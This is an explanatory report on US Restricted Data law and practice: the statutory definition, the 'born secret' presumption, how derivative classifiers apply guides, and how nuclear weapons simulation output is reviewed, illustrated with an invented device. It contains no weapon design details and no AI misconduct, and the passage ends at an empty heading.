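# Classifying the outputs of nuclear weapons simulations and of AI models trained on weapons data

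## What makes a fact or a number Restricted Data?

Restricted Data (RD) is the US legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons and the materials that fuel them. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and redefined it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force. The Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, administers RD for the whole government. Laboratory staff apply the category to reports, drawings, plots and data files, including the output of weapons simulations. The same law would cover text from a language model trained on those files. To decide whether a page is classified, a reviewer nearly always applies an earlier decision about the facts on the page, and those decisions start from the Act's definition.

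### The statutory definition

The definition is now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. RD means "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exclusion is for data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. An atomic weapon is a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to be a weapon, a prototype or a test device. Whatever carries the device is not part of the weapon if the two can be separated, so the term does not include a missile's engine.

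"Design" includes blueprints and the research and development data behind them, and under the Act, research and development includes theoretical analysis. A number that nobody has measured, such as a pressure that a computer code calculated for a weapon part, can therefore be RD.

Congress meant the definition to be broad. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the category, the first draft of the 1946 Act left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators found the line too hard to draw. One witness told the Senate committee that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". In early 1946, while Congress was still deliberating, news of Soviet espionage in the United States and Canada strengthened the case for tight control. The final Act covered the whole subject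 and left officials to release parts of it later. In 1954 Congress added the word "design" to the definition but also made release easier. The old test allowed publication only if it would not adversely affect the common defense and security. The new test allows publication if it would not create "undue risk", which leaves room for judgment.

Most other American secrets are National Security Information (NSI), a category based on a presidential executive order, currently number 13526. Information becomes NSI only when an authorized official decides to classify it. RD needs no such decision, because Congress classified its subject matter in advance.

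Unlike RD, NSI can lose its classification automatically, on a set date or after a set event. The department's regulation under the Act, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (Title 10, Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations), requires an authorized person to act before any RD becomes unclassified, even when the RD shares a document with NSI.

Restricted Data can be declassified. The U.S. Code requires the government to review RD continuously and release whatever it can publish without undue risk, and Part 1045 requires the department to re-examine its classification guides at least once every five years. (A classification guide is an approved list of instructions; each entry, or topic, gives the status of one kind of information.) A leak does not declassify information. Officials will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, but until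 they do declassify it, even a fact printed in library books can still be RD. People with access to RD must not comment on such a fact, since even a correction would help readers separate true claims from false ones.

### Information and matter, levels and categories

The eCFR text distinguishes information, which is the fact itself, from matter, which is anything physical or electronic that contains the fact, such as a report, an email, or a plot on a screen. If an engineer copies the mass of a part from a report into a notebook and then into a spreadsheet, the mass is still one piece of information, but it is now in three pieces of matter.

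Much of the system depends on this distinction between information and documents, because different people have authority over each. One senior official in the Department of Energy decides whether new information is RD. Trained reviewers throughout the government and its contractors decide whether a given report contains information already known to be RD. The distinction also gives "declassify" two meanings. An official can declassify a fact, which changes its status wherever it appears, or declassify a document by finding that it no longer contains anything classified.

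Classified information has a category and a level. The category identifies the legal basis for protection, and the level reflects how much harm disclosure could do. RD has three levels:

| Level | Expected result of unauthorized disclosure |
|---|---|
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage to national security; the information must also be vital to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage to national security |
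| Confidential | Undue risk to the common defense and security |

At each classification level, the responsible official must be able to identify or describe the harm. Most RD is Secret, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the notice that introduced the current version of Part 1045. For that reason, the department raised the minimum protection from Confidential to Secret for matter awaiting a classification decision.

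Information removed from RD can fall into two other categories. Formerly Restricted Data is information that the Energy and Defense Departments have jointly removed from RD because it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons. Despite its name, it is still classified. Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information is information about other countries' nuclear programs that the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence have jointly removed from RD for intelligence work.

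### What "born secret" means

Nuclear information is often called "born secret" or "born classified". Taken literally, this means anything inside the statutory definition is RD from the moment somebody produces it, before any official has looked at it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the doctrine in this literal form and explains the assumption behind it, that a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much to national security that it has to be controlled immediately.

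The idea suited the 1940s. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and for many years afterwards, most American atomic energy information originated inside secret government facilities anyway. The definition also covers facts that private citizens work out for themselves, but in those cases the regulation requires a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy.

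In its current form the doctrine is a presumption. Under the definitions in the August 2026 eCFR text, new information that falls within the definition of RD counts as RD until the Director of the department's Office of Classification decides its status, which is called the initial determination. The presumption does not bind the Director, who can find that the information needs no protection. It also does not apply to information outside the definition, such as a new result about ocean currents.

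There has also been at least one area where information became classified only some time after it was created. Enriching uranium means separating its isotopes, so a new method of doing this is plainly relevant to making special nuclear material. Yet under department procedures that *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces to notices of 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on methods other than gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge until the work showed a "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities.

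### How the Director decides

For new information to be classified as RD, it must fall within the definition, and its unauthorized release must "reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security". The second condition is important because the definition alone would cover a great deal of harmless nuclear science.

The eCFR text sets out what the Director has to consider. Some motives are off limits from the start. Nobody may classify information to hide a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Information that bears solely on the physical environment, or on the health and safety of workers or the public, cannot be held back either. The Director then looks at a list of presumptions about particular subjects and weighs seven criteria:

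- whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would damage the credibility of the classification system
- whether publication would help someone develop countermeasures to a US weapon or otherwise put the weapon in jeopardy
- whether it would hinder nonproliferation by significantly helping potential adversaries to build or improve weapons, produce the materials for them, or make other military use of nuclear energy
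- whether it would help terrorists to develop a weapon, produce nuclear materials or use such materials in an attack
- whether publication would harm US foreign relations
- whether publication would benefit the public, through debate, education or economic growth
- whether publication would help a government program by lowering its costs or making it more acceptable to the public

The terrorism criterion dates from the 2018 revision. The regulation assigns no weights to the seven criteria, so two officials could agree on every one and still reach different conclusions. If the Director still has significant doubt about the need to classify after weighing the criteria, the Director cannot classify the information. Until the Director decides, however, a laboratory that is unsure about the status of a new result within the definition must protect it.

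*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* questions whether the significant-doubt rule is consistent with the Act. The history discusses the 1998 version of the regulation, which already contained the rule, and points out that the statute itself makes information RD. On that reading, an official can decide whether a fact fits the definition but cannot decline to classify a fact that does. The fact would have to be declassified, which was a different official's job. The history also questions whether the Act allows "significant doubt" as a standard for declassification.

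The Act uses undue risk as a test for removing information from the Restricted Data category, and Part 1045 also uses it as a test for adding information. The difference seems small in practice, because on either view the information stays protected until an official acts, and the official considers much the same question about risk. The two views differ more over who has the power to answer that question.

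Only Congress can change the definition, but the Department of Energy can rewrite the criteria. In May 2026, the department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set Part 1045 to expire on July 13, 2031 unless the department extended it. The department withdrew that rule on July 9 after adverse comments, but an identical proposal was still pending when Foley & Lardner reported the withdrawal in *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 lapsed, RD would still exist as a category, but the seven criteria and the presumptions would lose their current legal basis.

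### The presumptions

The eCFR text lists six areas where information is presumptively RD and fourteen where it is presumptively unclassified. Basic science is in the unclassified group, including mathematics, chemistry, engineering and both theoretical and experimental physics. So are magnetic confinement fusion and generic nuclear weapons effects. The vulnerabilities of US weapons to sabotage, countermeasures or unauthorized use are in the RD group. Several of the remaining entries are close neighbors:

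| Subject | Starts as RD | Starts as unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions, even of retired weapons | The fact that weapons use certain safety features |
| Materials | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if principally useful only for weapon design and analysis | Properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys at standard temperature and pressure |
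| Yields | Specific yields of weapons, where related to their military use | The yield range of a US nuclear test, such as "20-150 kilotons" |
| Material production | Details of the critical steps or components | General descriptions and theory of operation |
| Reactors | Features of military reactors that civilian power reactors do not share or need | Civilian power reactors, apart from uranium enrichment technology |

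The table shows that subject alone seldom determines whether information is Restricted Data. A property of plutonium can be in either column, depending on the temperature and pressure. Replacing a range with a specific figure can move a yield from one column to the other. Mathematics is presumptively unclassified, but an equation that includes a real weapon's dimensions is also a detailed specification.

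Part 1045 treats the presumptions as a "starting point". They generally hold, but existing information in one of the areas does not determine the status of new information there. Anyone who wants a different result from the presumption has to explain why the fact differs from others in the same area. Even in a subject that the department has already declassified, the Director may classify new information unless it is already widespread in the open literature.

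### From a determination to a marking

An invented case shows how an initial determination differs from derivative classification, the everyday work of applying existing decisions to matter. Suppose a laboratory studies a device called the Lantern, which has a part called the collar. The two topics in the Lantern's classification guide are the collar's existence, which is unclassified, and its mass, which is Secret RD.

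An analyst writes a report that gives the mass. A derivative classifier, a reviewer with training and authority in that subject, finds the topic in the guide and has the report marked Secret RD. The classifier is applying the Director's earlier decision, which is recorded there, and does not judge whether the mass should be secret.

A month later, a simulation shows that the collar rings at a particular pitch if somebody drops the Lantern. No topic or other approved guidance covers the pitch. It is weapon design data, so it is presumptively RD, but the classifier cannot make the initial determination. The question goes to the Director, who has 90 days from receiving the report to answer. The Director might conclude that an outsider could work out the mass from the pitch, and make the pitch Secret RD as well. Or the Director might find that the pitch reveals nothing, because dozens of ordinary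 objects ring at the same one, and make it unclassified.

Suppose the Director classifies the pitch and adds a topic to the guide. Derivative classifiers can then mark the next fifty reports that mention it without asking the Director again. According to a Department of Energy notice, the department added the word "derivative" to the reviewers' title in 2018 to make clear that all their decisions are of this kind.

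## Who may decide that a document is classified, and by what steps?

The Director of the Office of Classification decides which facts are classified, and derivative classifiers apply those decisions to documents. The eCFR's *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in Part 1045, sets the basic rules for this work, which bind every federal agency that handles Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), or Order 475.2B, adds more detailed and sometimes stricter rules for the department and the contractors that run its weapons laboratories.

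### Appointment, training and liability

Employees who write a new document in a "classified subject area" must have a derivative classifier review it if it might contain classified information. The order defines such an area as any subject for which the department has issued classification guidance. The rule also applies to facts copied from public sources. *All materials within a Classified Subject Area must be reviewed*, a notice from the department contractor UCOR, goes further and requires a review of every document in such an area, even if its contents are unclassified.

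At each laboratory, a Classification Officer manages the classification program and appoints the derivative classifiers. These classifiers can be government or contractor employees, but they must know the subject and the department's classification policy. Each written appointment lists the effective date, the subject areas, the jurisdiction and any special limits on the person's authority. The order's examples of subject areas are nuclear weapon design, gas centrifuges, and safeguards and security. A jurisdiction might be one office or a whole site. Someone with authority over only weapon design documents at one laboratory therefore cannot review a centrifuge report there. They also cannot review a weapon design report from another laboratory unless that laboratory's Classification Officer has agreed to the appointment.

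Other agencies have slightly looser rules. Under the eCFR, an agency can designate a position instead of a named person, and the Defense Department's military and civilian employees need the training but no written designation. A classifier from one agency can work for another in the same subject areas if the second agency accepts the existing authority.

Derivative classifiers cannot delegate their authority, even to a colleague who fills in for them while they are on leave. A site therefore needs enough appointed classifiers in each subject to cover absences.

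Classifiers take a course and pass an examination before they are appointed. The course covers how to use the guides, how to mark documents and what to do when guidance is missing. Classifiers retrain every two years. If a classifier misses the deadline, the Department of Energy order suspends their authority until they complete the training. If they have still not completed it after another 90 days, the appointing official must end their authority.

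The department's headquarters is more demanding. A report on its classification guidance (Department of Energy, 2022) describes a separate practical test for each area in which a candidate wants authority. Each test consists of sentences, paragraphs or multiple-choice questions, and for each one the candidate must give the correct level and category and cite the guide topic that supports the answer. A candidate who wants broad authority must pass more than 30 tests, covering nearly 50 guides. Classifiers repeat the test for each of their areas every four years. At the time of the report, headquarters had 534 certified classifiers, almost half of them at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons.

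The order makes practical exercises optional for classifiers at the laboratories, and the appointing official decides whether their retraining includes a test. A laboratory could therefore appoint someone who has passed an examination on the rules but has never practiced classifying a document. Many laboratories may well do more than the order requires.

The order forbids penalizing classifiers for misclassifying a document if the decision was within their authority and followed from a reasonable interpretation of the guidance. But classifiers who misclassify a document knowingly, willfully or negligently can lose their authority or face disciplinary action. The order's examples include classifying without authority and failing to obtain a required review.

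This protection matters because guide topics often need interpretation. If classifiers could be punished whenever someone later judged a document too sensitive for its marking, they would be safer classifying anything doubtful. They probably still have some incentive to do so, since an under-marked document that leaks attracts far more attention than an over-marked one locked in a safe. The order also requires the training to cover the importance of avoiding over-classification.

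### How a guide is built and kept current

In September 2022 the Department of Energy had 128 classification guides, five more than when its review began. The department was mainly checking guidance on National Security Information, and found 3,374 topics of that kind in 88 of the guides. It did not count the Restricted Data topics, so the total is higher.

Each guide covers a particular activity, program or subject. The department has no single guide to everything, because people who work on one subject may not have a need to know about another. The eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data* requires agencies to restrict even unclassified guides to people who need them. A list of secret topics can help an adversary even if it does not include the secrets.

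An analyst in the Office of Classification drafts a guide with a working group of subject experts and classification staff from the affected sites. New analysts typically spend up to three months reviewing documents before they write any guidance, to learn where guides are hard to apply. During drafting, reviewers compare every topic with related topics in other guides to make sure the same fact has the same status in all of them. The Director then approves the guide. NNSA must also agree if the information belongs to its programs.

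Classifiers see a short statement and a classification for each topic, but the department also records the reason for the classification, the history of changes to the topic, and links to other topics on the same information. When the status of a fact changes, analysts can follow the links to find every other topic that needs revision.

Writing a new guide often takes a long time, so the department uses classification bulletins for urgent decisions. A bulletin is a guide with a narrow scope, and classifiers can rely on it as they would on a full guide. Its contents go into the full guide at the next revision. Laboratories can draft more detailed guides based on existing guidance for their own work, but the Director has to approve those too.

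Under the Department of Energy order, Classification Officers have 60 days to pass new guidance to their classifiers. They have 90 days to check whether it affects any guide their own site has written, and to propose changes. A classifier could work from an outdated guide for some weeks. If that guide still lists a fact as secret after the department has declassified it, the classifier will overprotect some documents. If the department has raised the classification of something, using the outdated guide could release secret information, so officers must distribute such changes as soon as possible. Each guide must also be reviewed in full every five years.

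Here is a page from an invented guide for the Lantern, the imaginary device from the previous section. The guide's short title is CG-LAN-1, and this page covers the shutter.

| Topic | Information | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | The fact that the Lantern has a shutter | Unclassified |
| 3.2 | The number of blades in the shutter | Confidential RD |
| 3.3 | The time the shutter takes to close (Note: the statement that it closes in "under a minute" is unclassified) | Secret RD |

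### One decision, from start to finish

An engineer writes a memo with the title "Annual test". It reads: "The Lantern's shutter passed its annual test. All nine blades moved freely. The shutter closed in four seconds." Until somebody reviews the memo, the engineer has to protect it as a working paper, at the highest level and category it might contain. The rules do not set out the review as a numbered procedure, but together they require roughly these steps:

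1. The classifier checks that the memo is within their authority. Their written description has to cover both Lantern design and documents from the engineer's organization. If it does not, the memo goes to another classifier.

2. The classifier finds the current guide for the subject and looks for topics that match what the memo is about. In this case all three topics on the shutter page apply.

3. The classifier compares each statement with the topics. The first sentence reveals only that the Lantern has a shutter, which is unclassified. The number of blades is Confidential RD, and the closing time is Secret RD. The classifier also has to consider whether the statements reveal something more sensitive in combination.

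4. The memo as a whole takes the highest result, which is Secret RD. Two of its three sentences would need less protection on their own.

5. The classifier marks the memo or authorizes someone else to do so. "Secret" goes at the top and bottom of the front page, along with a standard warning that the document contains Restricted Data. The title has its own marking, which here would be "U" for unclassified. If the memo had more pages, each would need a marking as well.

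6. The classifier completes a "classification authority block" on the front page. It gives the classifier's name and position, and identifies the guide by short title, date and issuing agency. For RD, it has no declassification date.

The authority block shows later readers who made the decision and on what basis. It does not have to cite the topic number, so anyone checking the decision may have to search the guide again. The order requires the block only on documents the classifier finds to be classified. If the engineer's memo had stopped after the first sentence, the classifier would simply have confirmed that it was unclassified.

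Portion marking is optional for documents that contain RD, and each agency sets its own policy. If the memo has no portion marks, a reader knows only that something in it is Secret. Portion marks would show that only the third sentence is Secret, so the reader could safely repeat the first one in an unclassified email, subject to review.

Classifiers use judgment mostly when they compare statements with topics. Suppose the engineer had written that the shutter closes "about as fast as you can say its name". That sentence contains no number, but it gives a fairly good idea of the closing time. One classifier might decide that it falls under topic 3.3, while another might think it reveals no more than "under a minute". Both readings seem reasonable, and the rule against penalties would protect either classifier.

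Under Part 1045, a classifier can use an earlier document with portion markings instead of a guide, and copy the classification of the relevant paragraph. The department's order is stricter for RD and allows this only if a Classification Officer or a more senior program officer has authorized it. That seems sensible, because the department reviews its guides regularly, but the markings on an old report stay the same unless somebody has a reason to review them.

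### When no topic fits

Suppose the memo has a fourth sentence, about a groove the blades have worn in the Lantern's frame. No topic covers wear, so the classifier cannot decide alone whether the sentence is classified.

The classifier first asks the local classification office for help, since another guide may cover the subject. If no current guidance exists, the Department of Energy order lets the classifier use a topic in a canceled guide to support a finding that the information is unclassified, but not a finding that it is classified.

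If nobody can find guidance, the question goes to the Director through the agency's Restricted Data Management Official, the main contact for RD matters. Within the Energy Department, the Director also holds that post. Under the eCFR text, the Director has 30 days from receiving the question to establish whether existing guidance already classifies the information and, if so, to supply that guidance. Otherwise the Director makes an initial determination, using the criteria and presumptions described in the previous section, and must report the result within 90 days of receiving the question.

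Until there is a determination, the laboratory must protect the memo at least as Secret RD. If the memo might contain Top Secret information, the order requires protection at that level. Part 1045 does not provide for a missed deadline, but because the protection stays in place, a delay cannot make the memo unclassified by default, though it can hold up the engineer's work. Similarly, when two guides conflict, the classifier asks the classification office and protects the document at the more restrictive level until the office answers.

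The Director's answer goes into a guide where appropriate, so this route works well when new questions are uncommon and the answers can be reused. It would work less well for a project that produced new kinds of information every day.

### Why other decisions need other people

A derivative classifier can classify a document, but often cannot undo the decision. Within the Energy Department, the main powers are divided as follows:

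| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Decide whether new information is RD | Director of the Office of Classification |
| Classify an unmarked document, or confirm that it is unclassified | Derivative classifier |
| Raise the classification of a document | Derivative classifier |
| Lower the classification of a document | Derivative declassifier |
| Declassify a document | Two reviewers, at least one of them a derivative declassifier |
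| Approve a document in a classified subject area for public release | Classification Officer, or a derivative classifier with written authority for this |

A derivative declassifier is a separate official with authority to downgrade or declassify documents in particular subjects. The requirements are higher than for a classifier. A declassifier needs a relevant degree or work experience and has to pass an examination at every retraining. The laboratory's own Classification Officer can appoint a classifier, but only the Director or the NNSA Classification Officer can appoint a declassifier. In 2022 headquarters had 180 declassifiers, about a third of the number of classifiers.

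The rules contain no detailed explanation of this division, but it fits the consequences of different mistakes. If a classifier marks a harmless memo Secret, the memo becomes harder to use, but somebody can correct the marking later. If an official wrongly declassifies a secret memo, people may copy it and send it to readers without clearances, and nobody can reliably get it back. Raising a classification therefore takes one person with ordinary authority, while removing it takes two different people who know the subject. The first reviewer can be a classifier or a declassifier, but the second must be a declassifier.

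The regulation and the department's order differ on who may lower a document's level, for instance from Secret to Confidential. The eCFR text of the regulation lets a derivative classifier do this based on a guide, but not based on an earlier document. The order lets only declassifiers do it. The two are compatible because the regulation sets rules for the whole government and the order adds rules for one department, but a classifier at a weapons laboratory may have less authority than one at another agency. Neither lets an ordinary derivative classifier declassify a document or move it out of the RD category.

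Suppose there are two copies of a one-sentence memo saying that the Lantern has a shutter. One is unmarked, and the other is mistakenly marked Secret RD. A single classifier can confirm that the unmarked copy is unclassified, but declassifying the marked copy takes two reviewers, including a declassifier, even though the contents and the guide are the same. The extra review makes sense because an existing marking is some evidence that an earlier reviewer saw a problem, and the second reviewer may need to find out what it was.

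A document in a classified subject area needs a further review before public release, even if an ordinary classifier has found it unclassified. This requirement includes web pages, statements to news organizations and testimony to Congress. It also applies to complete sections taken from a classified report, even if they are already marked unclassified, although such sections need no new review for internal use.

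The same division applies to removing the classified parts of a document. For internal use, a derivative classifier can take the RD portions out of a portion-marked document from their own agency, as long as someone with the right authority reviews what remains. For a public version, the document must go to the officials who handle release. Two reviewers mark the passages to remove, including enough text that a reader cannot reconstruct the secret. If the Lantern memo also said that the shutter has three hinges with three blades on each, a reader could still work out the number of blades after the word "nine" was deleted. Another person then compares the redacted version with the marked one to check that all the marked passages are gone.

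Employees who disagree with a classification can challenge it, and the department may not retaliate. The order encourages them to resolve the matter locally, but they can write to the Director at any time and should receive an answer within 60 days. If the Director rejects the challenge, they can appeal to the head of the office above the Director's. A panel of several agencies hears further appeals about National Security Information, but not about RD. When an employee challenges the Director's own determination about RD, the Director decides the challenge, and the only appeal is to an official in the same chain of command.

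### What changed in 2026

The sections of Part 1045 on officials' and classifiers' responsibilities were last amended in June 2023, according to the eCFR. The eCFR page for Part 1045 also showed new amendment dates in July and August 2026, but those apply to all of Title 10, a large collection of energy regulations. A pending proposal would let Part 1045 expire, but it would not change the rules on derivative classification in the meantime.

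The status of Order 475.2B is less certain. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) announced revised directives for the department's laboratories, plants and sites on August 13, 2026, under an initiative previously known as Project Velocity. The announcement does not name individual orders, and published counts differ. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) puts the first phase at about 58 directives. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 46 revised directives and four canceled ones, and asked the department's inspector general to investigate. They raised concerns about safety, reporting and oversight of contractors, but did not mention classification.

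The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), or Order 470.7, gives better evidence. This security order from the same summer replaced eight older ones at the facilities it covers. Order 475.2B is not among the eight, so it probably remains in force. But it relies on one of them, Order 471.6 on information security, for some of the rules on portion marking and on documents with foreign government information. Classifiers at the affected sites now have to look for those rules elsewhere.

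Any further change would reach the laboratories through their contracts. When the department cancels a directive, a contractor must still follow the version in its contract until the two sides amend the contract. An amendment can happen quickly. *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which lists the directives that bind Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, shows Order 470.7 taking effect there on August 18, five days after the department's announcement.

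## How is the output of a classified simulation reviewed?

A simulation on a classified computer can write thousands of files, including logs, tables, images and snapshots of every quantity the code calculates. Each file counts as matter, so it comes under the same guides and derivative classifiers as an engineer's memo. But most simulation files exist only so the author can check the run or make a plot. The rules let authors keep such files for a time without a classification decision, as long as the files have enough protection.

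### The rule in section 1045.145

Part 1045 has a short section, 1045.145, on output from classified computer systems. Under the eCFR text, output needs no additional review if it is one of the following:

- a final product with the proper markings, which a person with the right authority has already reviewed
- a working paper with the proper markings

All other output needs a review. If an engineer prints a finished report that a classifier has already reviewed and marked, the printout is a copy and doesn't need another review. A printed table of raw results can also go without review for now if it carries the date, the words "Working Paper" and a Secret RD marking. If the same table has no markings, it has to go to a classifier.

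The section seems to contain a drafting mistake. It requires review "in accordance with § 1045.30", but section 1045.30 contains only definitions. The review procedure is in section 1045.125, and the instructions for derivative classification are in section 1045.130. The same number appears in the Department of Energy's 2018 notice that added the section. Somebody most likely dropped a digit from 1045.130. The notice's marking rules contain a similar error: they cite paragraph (d) of section 1045.40, which has no such paragraph, where 1045.140 clearly fits. The reference to 1045.30 could also be left over from the older regulation, where that section opened the rules on generating and reviewing documents. Both errors were still in the text in August 2026. They probably make little practical difference, because on any plausible reading a derivative classifier reviews the output using a guide.

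The Department of Energy order has its own version of the rule for printed output, with an exception for programs that always produce the same kind of output. Once someone has verified that a program is consistent, the Classification Officer can decide that its output is always, for example, Confidential RD or unclassified. That decision covers every later printout with the same fields. If anyone adds or revises a field, the output needs a new review.

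This exception suits a program that fills in a form, such as a monthly stock list, better than it suits a general physics code. A physics code may print pressure and temperature after every run, whether it models a weapon part or a textbook problem, so the fields alone do not determine the classification. A Classification Officer could perhaps still use the exception for a code that models only one device.

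Los Alamos may be stricter. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) tells classifiers that they must review all printed output from classified systems. That includes output from nuclear material inventory software, however the system marks it, even though such software seems to fit the exception. The handbook refers readers to the order for the complete requirements, so it may be simplifying the rule rather than adding to it.

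### Working papers

A working paper is matter that nobody has reviewed yet, or that its author expects to revise. The author can mark it without being a derivative classifier. Under the eCFR text, the author has to:

- date it on creation or at the last change
- mark the top and bottom of each page with the highest level and category the contents might have
- write "Draft" or "Working Paper" on the front
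- protect it at that level and category

The order also allows the author to mark every page at the highest level and category of any information on the computer system, instead of working out the highest potential level for each page. Laboratory staff call this practice marking output at "system high". Many classified systems print this marking automatically, and according to Sinkula it is usually Secret RD. A page containing only the date of the run would then be marked Secret RD.

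A system-high marking is provisional because nobody has yet decided the page's classification. This makes it easier to remove than a classifier's marking. Los Alamos requires only one derivative classifier to remove it, instead of the usual two reviewers.

A working paper needs a classifier's review and final markings as soon as any of three things happens:

1. It leaves the "originating activity". The 2018 notice defines this as the development of specific matter within an organization, within a working group or between persons. Sending a draft for classification review is part of the activity. Two engineers who are writing a report together can therefore exchange drafts, apparently even if they work at different laboratories. If one of them gives the draft to another team that only wants to use the results, it has probably left the activity.

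2. Someone keeps it for more than 180 days after its date of origin or last change.

3. Someone files it permanently.

The 180 days run from the last change, so an engineer who updates a results table every month could keep it as a working paper for years. The Department of Energy's *Administrative Change to DOE O 471.6 Admin Chg 2, Information Security* (2015) calls such frequently changed documents "living" and gives the example of documents in an ongoing experiment or study. A site that uses this rule must describe in its security plan how it will show that the documents are living. The 2026 security order has replaced this order at the facilities it covers, but the period also runs from the last change under the federal regulation.

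### Why classifiers see little of the raw output

Most raw output probably never meets any of the three conditions. For example, an engineer may open a snapshot, notice a wrong setting and delete the file, or use a log for a few weeks without moving it off the classified system. Sinkula tells staff to destroy working papers when they no longer need them. While the files are on the system, they have the strictest protection that anything there requires, so a review could only lower it. Skipping the review therefore doesn't increase the risk of disclosure.

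The rule suits archived results less well. The Los Alamos definition of a document includes computer input, memory and output, and the laboratory applies the 180-day limit to electronic documents as well as paper ones. Read literally, the rule requires a classifier's decision on any data file that a laboratory keeps unchanged for a year.

The classifier may not have to read every number. If the guide makes a certain quantity Secret RD, every file in the archive contains that quantity, and nothing on the system is more sensitive, the classifier could mark the whole archive Secret RD from a description of its contents. It would be much harder to find the whole archive unclassified, because a single classified value would make that decision wrong.

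This arrangement overprotects some output. An engineer might want to show a colleague on an unclassified network that the code runs faster after an upgrade. The plot may be harmless, but it is marked Secret RD until a classifier reviews it. Requests for review therefore come mainly from people who want to use output elsewhere or are turning it into a finished report.

### What a classifier looks for in numbers

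Neither the regulation nor the order has separate criteria for numerical output. A classifier checks a plot against the guide much as they would check a sentence, but first has to work out which facts a reader could get from it. A plot of a shutter's position against time, with a scale on both axes, reveals the closing time even if the words "closing time" appear nowhere.

Sinkula suggests that reviewers always ask how people use the information, what a reader could infer from it in context, and whether it could combine with other unclassified information to form something classified. These questions lead to more specific checks for plots, tables and data files.

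The classifier needs to know what each number measures. Guide topics usually apply to a particular quantity, so nobody can review a column headed "v3" until the author explains it. The classifier also needs the units and scale, because a guide may classify an exact figure but not a range.

Labels sometimes reveal more than the data, so the classifier also has to read the title, legend, caption and file name. Los Alamos wants the titles of classified documents to be unclassified except in extraordinary circumstances, because staff copy them into mail logs, databases and receipts. File names end up in similar places, and a name like "shutter-closes-in-4s" would give away sensitive information regardless of what the file contains.

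Simulation outputs with the same fields and units can have a different classification status depending on the object modeled. A code's solution to a textbook problem about a swinging door is ordinary engineering. If someone gives the door the dimensions of a part from a secret device, the output describes that part.

The hardest check is whether a reader could use the results to work out something secret, such as one of the inputs. If a result follows from a simple formula, anyone who knows the result and all but one of the inputs can often calculate the missing one. The classifier has to understand the physics to notice this. Los Alamos classifiers are almost always senior employees with expertise in a relevant area of science or engineering. The handbook also tells them not to review a subject they don't know well enough, even if their written authority covers it.

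Authors cannot avoid these checks by splitting a result into pieces. The handbook's "Keystone Principle" forbids dividing classified information into parts that are all unclassified. For example, an engineer could not send a curve without its scale in one email and the scale in another.

### Moving a file to an unclassified system

A classifier must determine that a plot is unclassified before an engineer can copy it from the classified system to an office computer on an unclassified network. The Department of Energy's 2015 security order allows people to send classified matter electronically only if both the sending and receiving systems are approved for its level and category, and an unclassified network has no such approval.

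A file is harder to review than a printed page because it can contain information that isn't visible on the screen. Sinkula warns that most word processors retain information about deleted material. If an author deletes the classified parts of a report, the file keeps its original classification level until someone runs a department-approved scrubbing program on it. Similarly, a spreadsheet with a chart of simulation results may also contain the full table of results, and an image file may include the name of the folder it came from.

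If an author takes a table from a finished classified report to use as a separate unclassified document, Los Alamos requires both a classifier and a declassifier to review the table, whether the author pastes or retypes it.

Separating the unclassified material is easier before a classified report is final. While authors are still writing the report, they can delete the classified parts and save the rest as a new document with "Unclassified Version" in the title. One derivative classifier can then confirm that it is unclassified. Once the classified report is final, the same job takes two reviewers. Part 1045 encourages authors to put the RD in a classified addendum when they want to make as much as possible available to the public or to simplify handling.

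Classified output sometimes reaches an unclassified computer by mistake. At Los Alamos, the recipient must notify the laboratory's Security Incident Team, and a classifier with authority in the subject reviews the file. A classifier without that authority must mark the file as a working paper at the highest suspected level and refer it to someone else.

Authors can try to make results less sensitive before a review. One method is normalization, dividing every value by a reference value and plotting only the ratios. Another is to simulate a surrogate, a harmless object or material that stands in for the real one. The Los Alamos handbook has no special rule for either method, so a classifier has to rely on the guide topics and the three general questions. Dividing every pressure by the peak pressure hides the peak only if readers cannot find it some other way. A surrogate could reveal a lot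 if its author copied the dimensions from the real device instead of making them up.

### Talks and journal articles

A plot on a classified subject needs a public-release review before it appears in a public talk or an article. According to Sinkula, only the Classification Officer or an analyst in the Classification Office can do this review at Los Alamos, a stricter practice than the department's order requires. A page on the laboratory's internal unclassified web servers needs review by only one derivative classifier.

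Los Alamos also has "Designated Unclassified Subject Areas". A paper in one of these areas can go through the laboratory's general system for releasing scientific information without being reviewed by the Classification Office.

A reviewer approves a particular text, and later changes can undo the approval. If a journal referee asks for numbers on an axis that had none, the author cannot add them without another review. The contractor UCOR reminds its staff that adding information to a reviewed document creates a new document, which must also be reviewed. Los Alamos similarly warns that a recipient's comments on an unclassified email may create a classified association.

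Talks are harder to control, because the audience can ask about things that were not on the slides. A reviewer can approve the slides in advance, but the speaker has to judge each answer on the spot. The ban on commenting on leaked facts also applies to these answers.

### One run, four results

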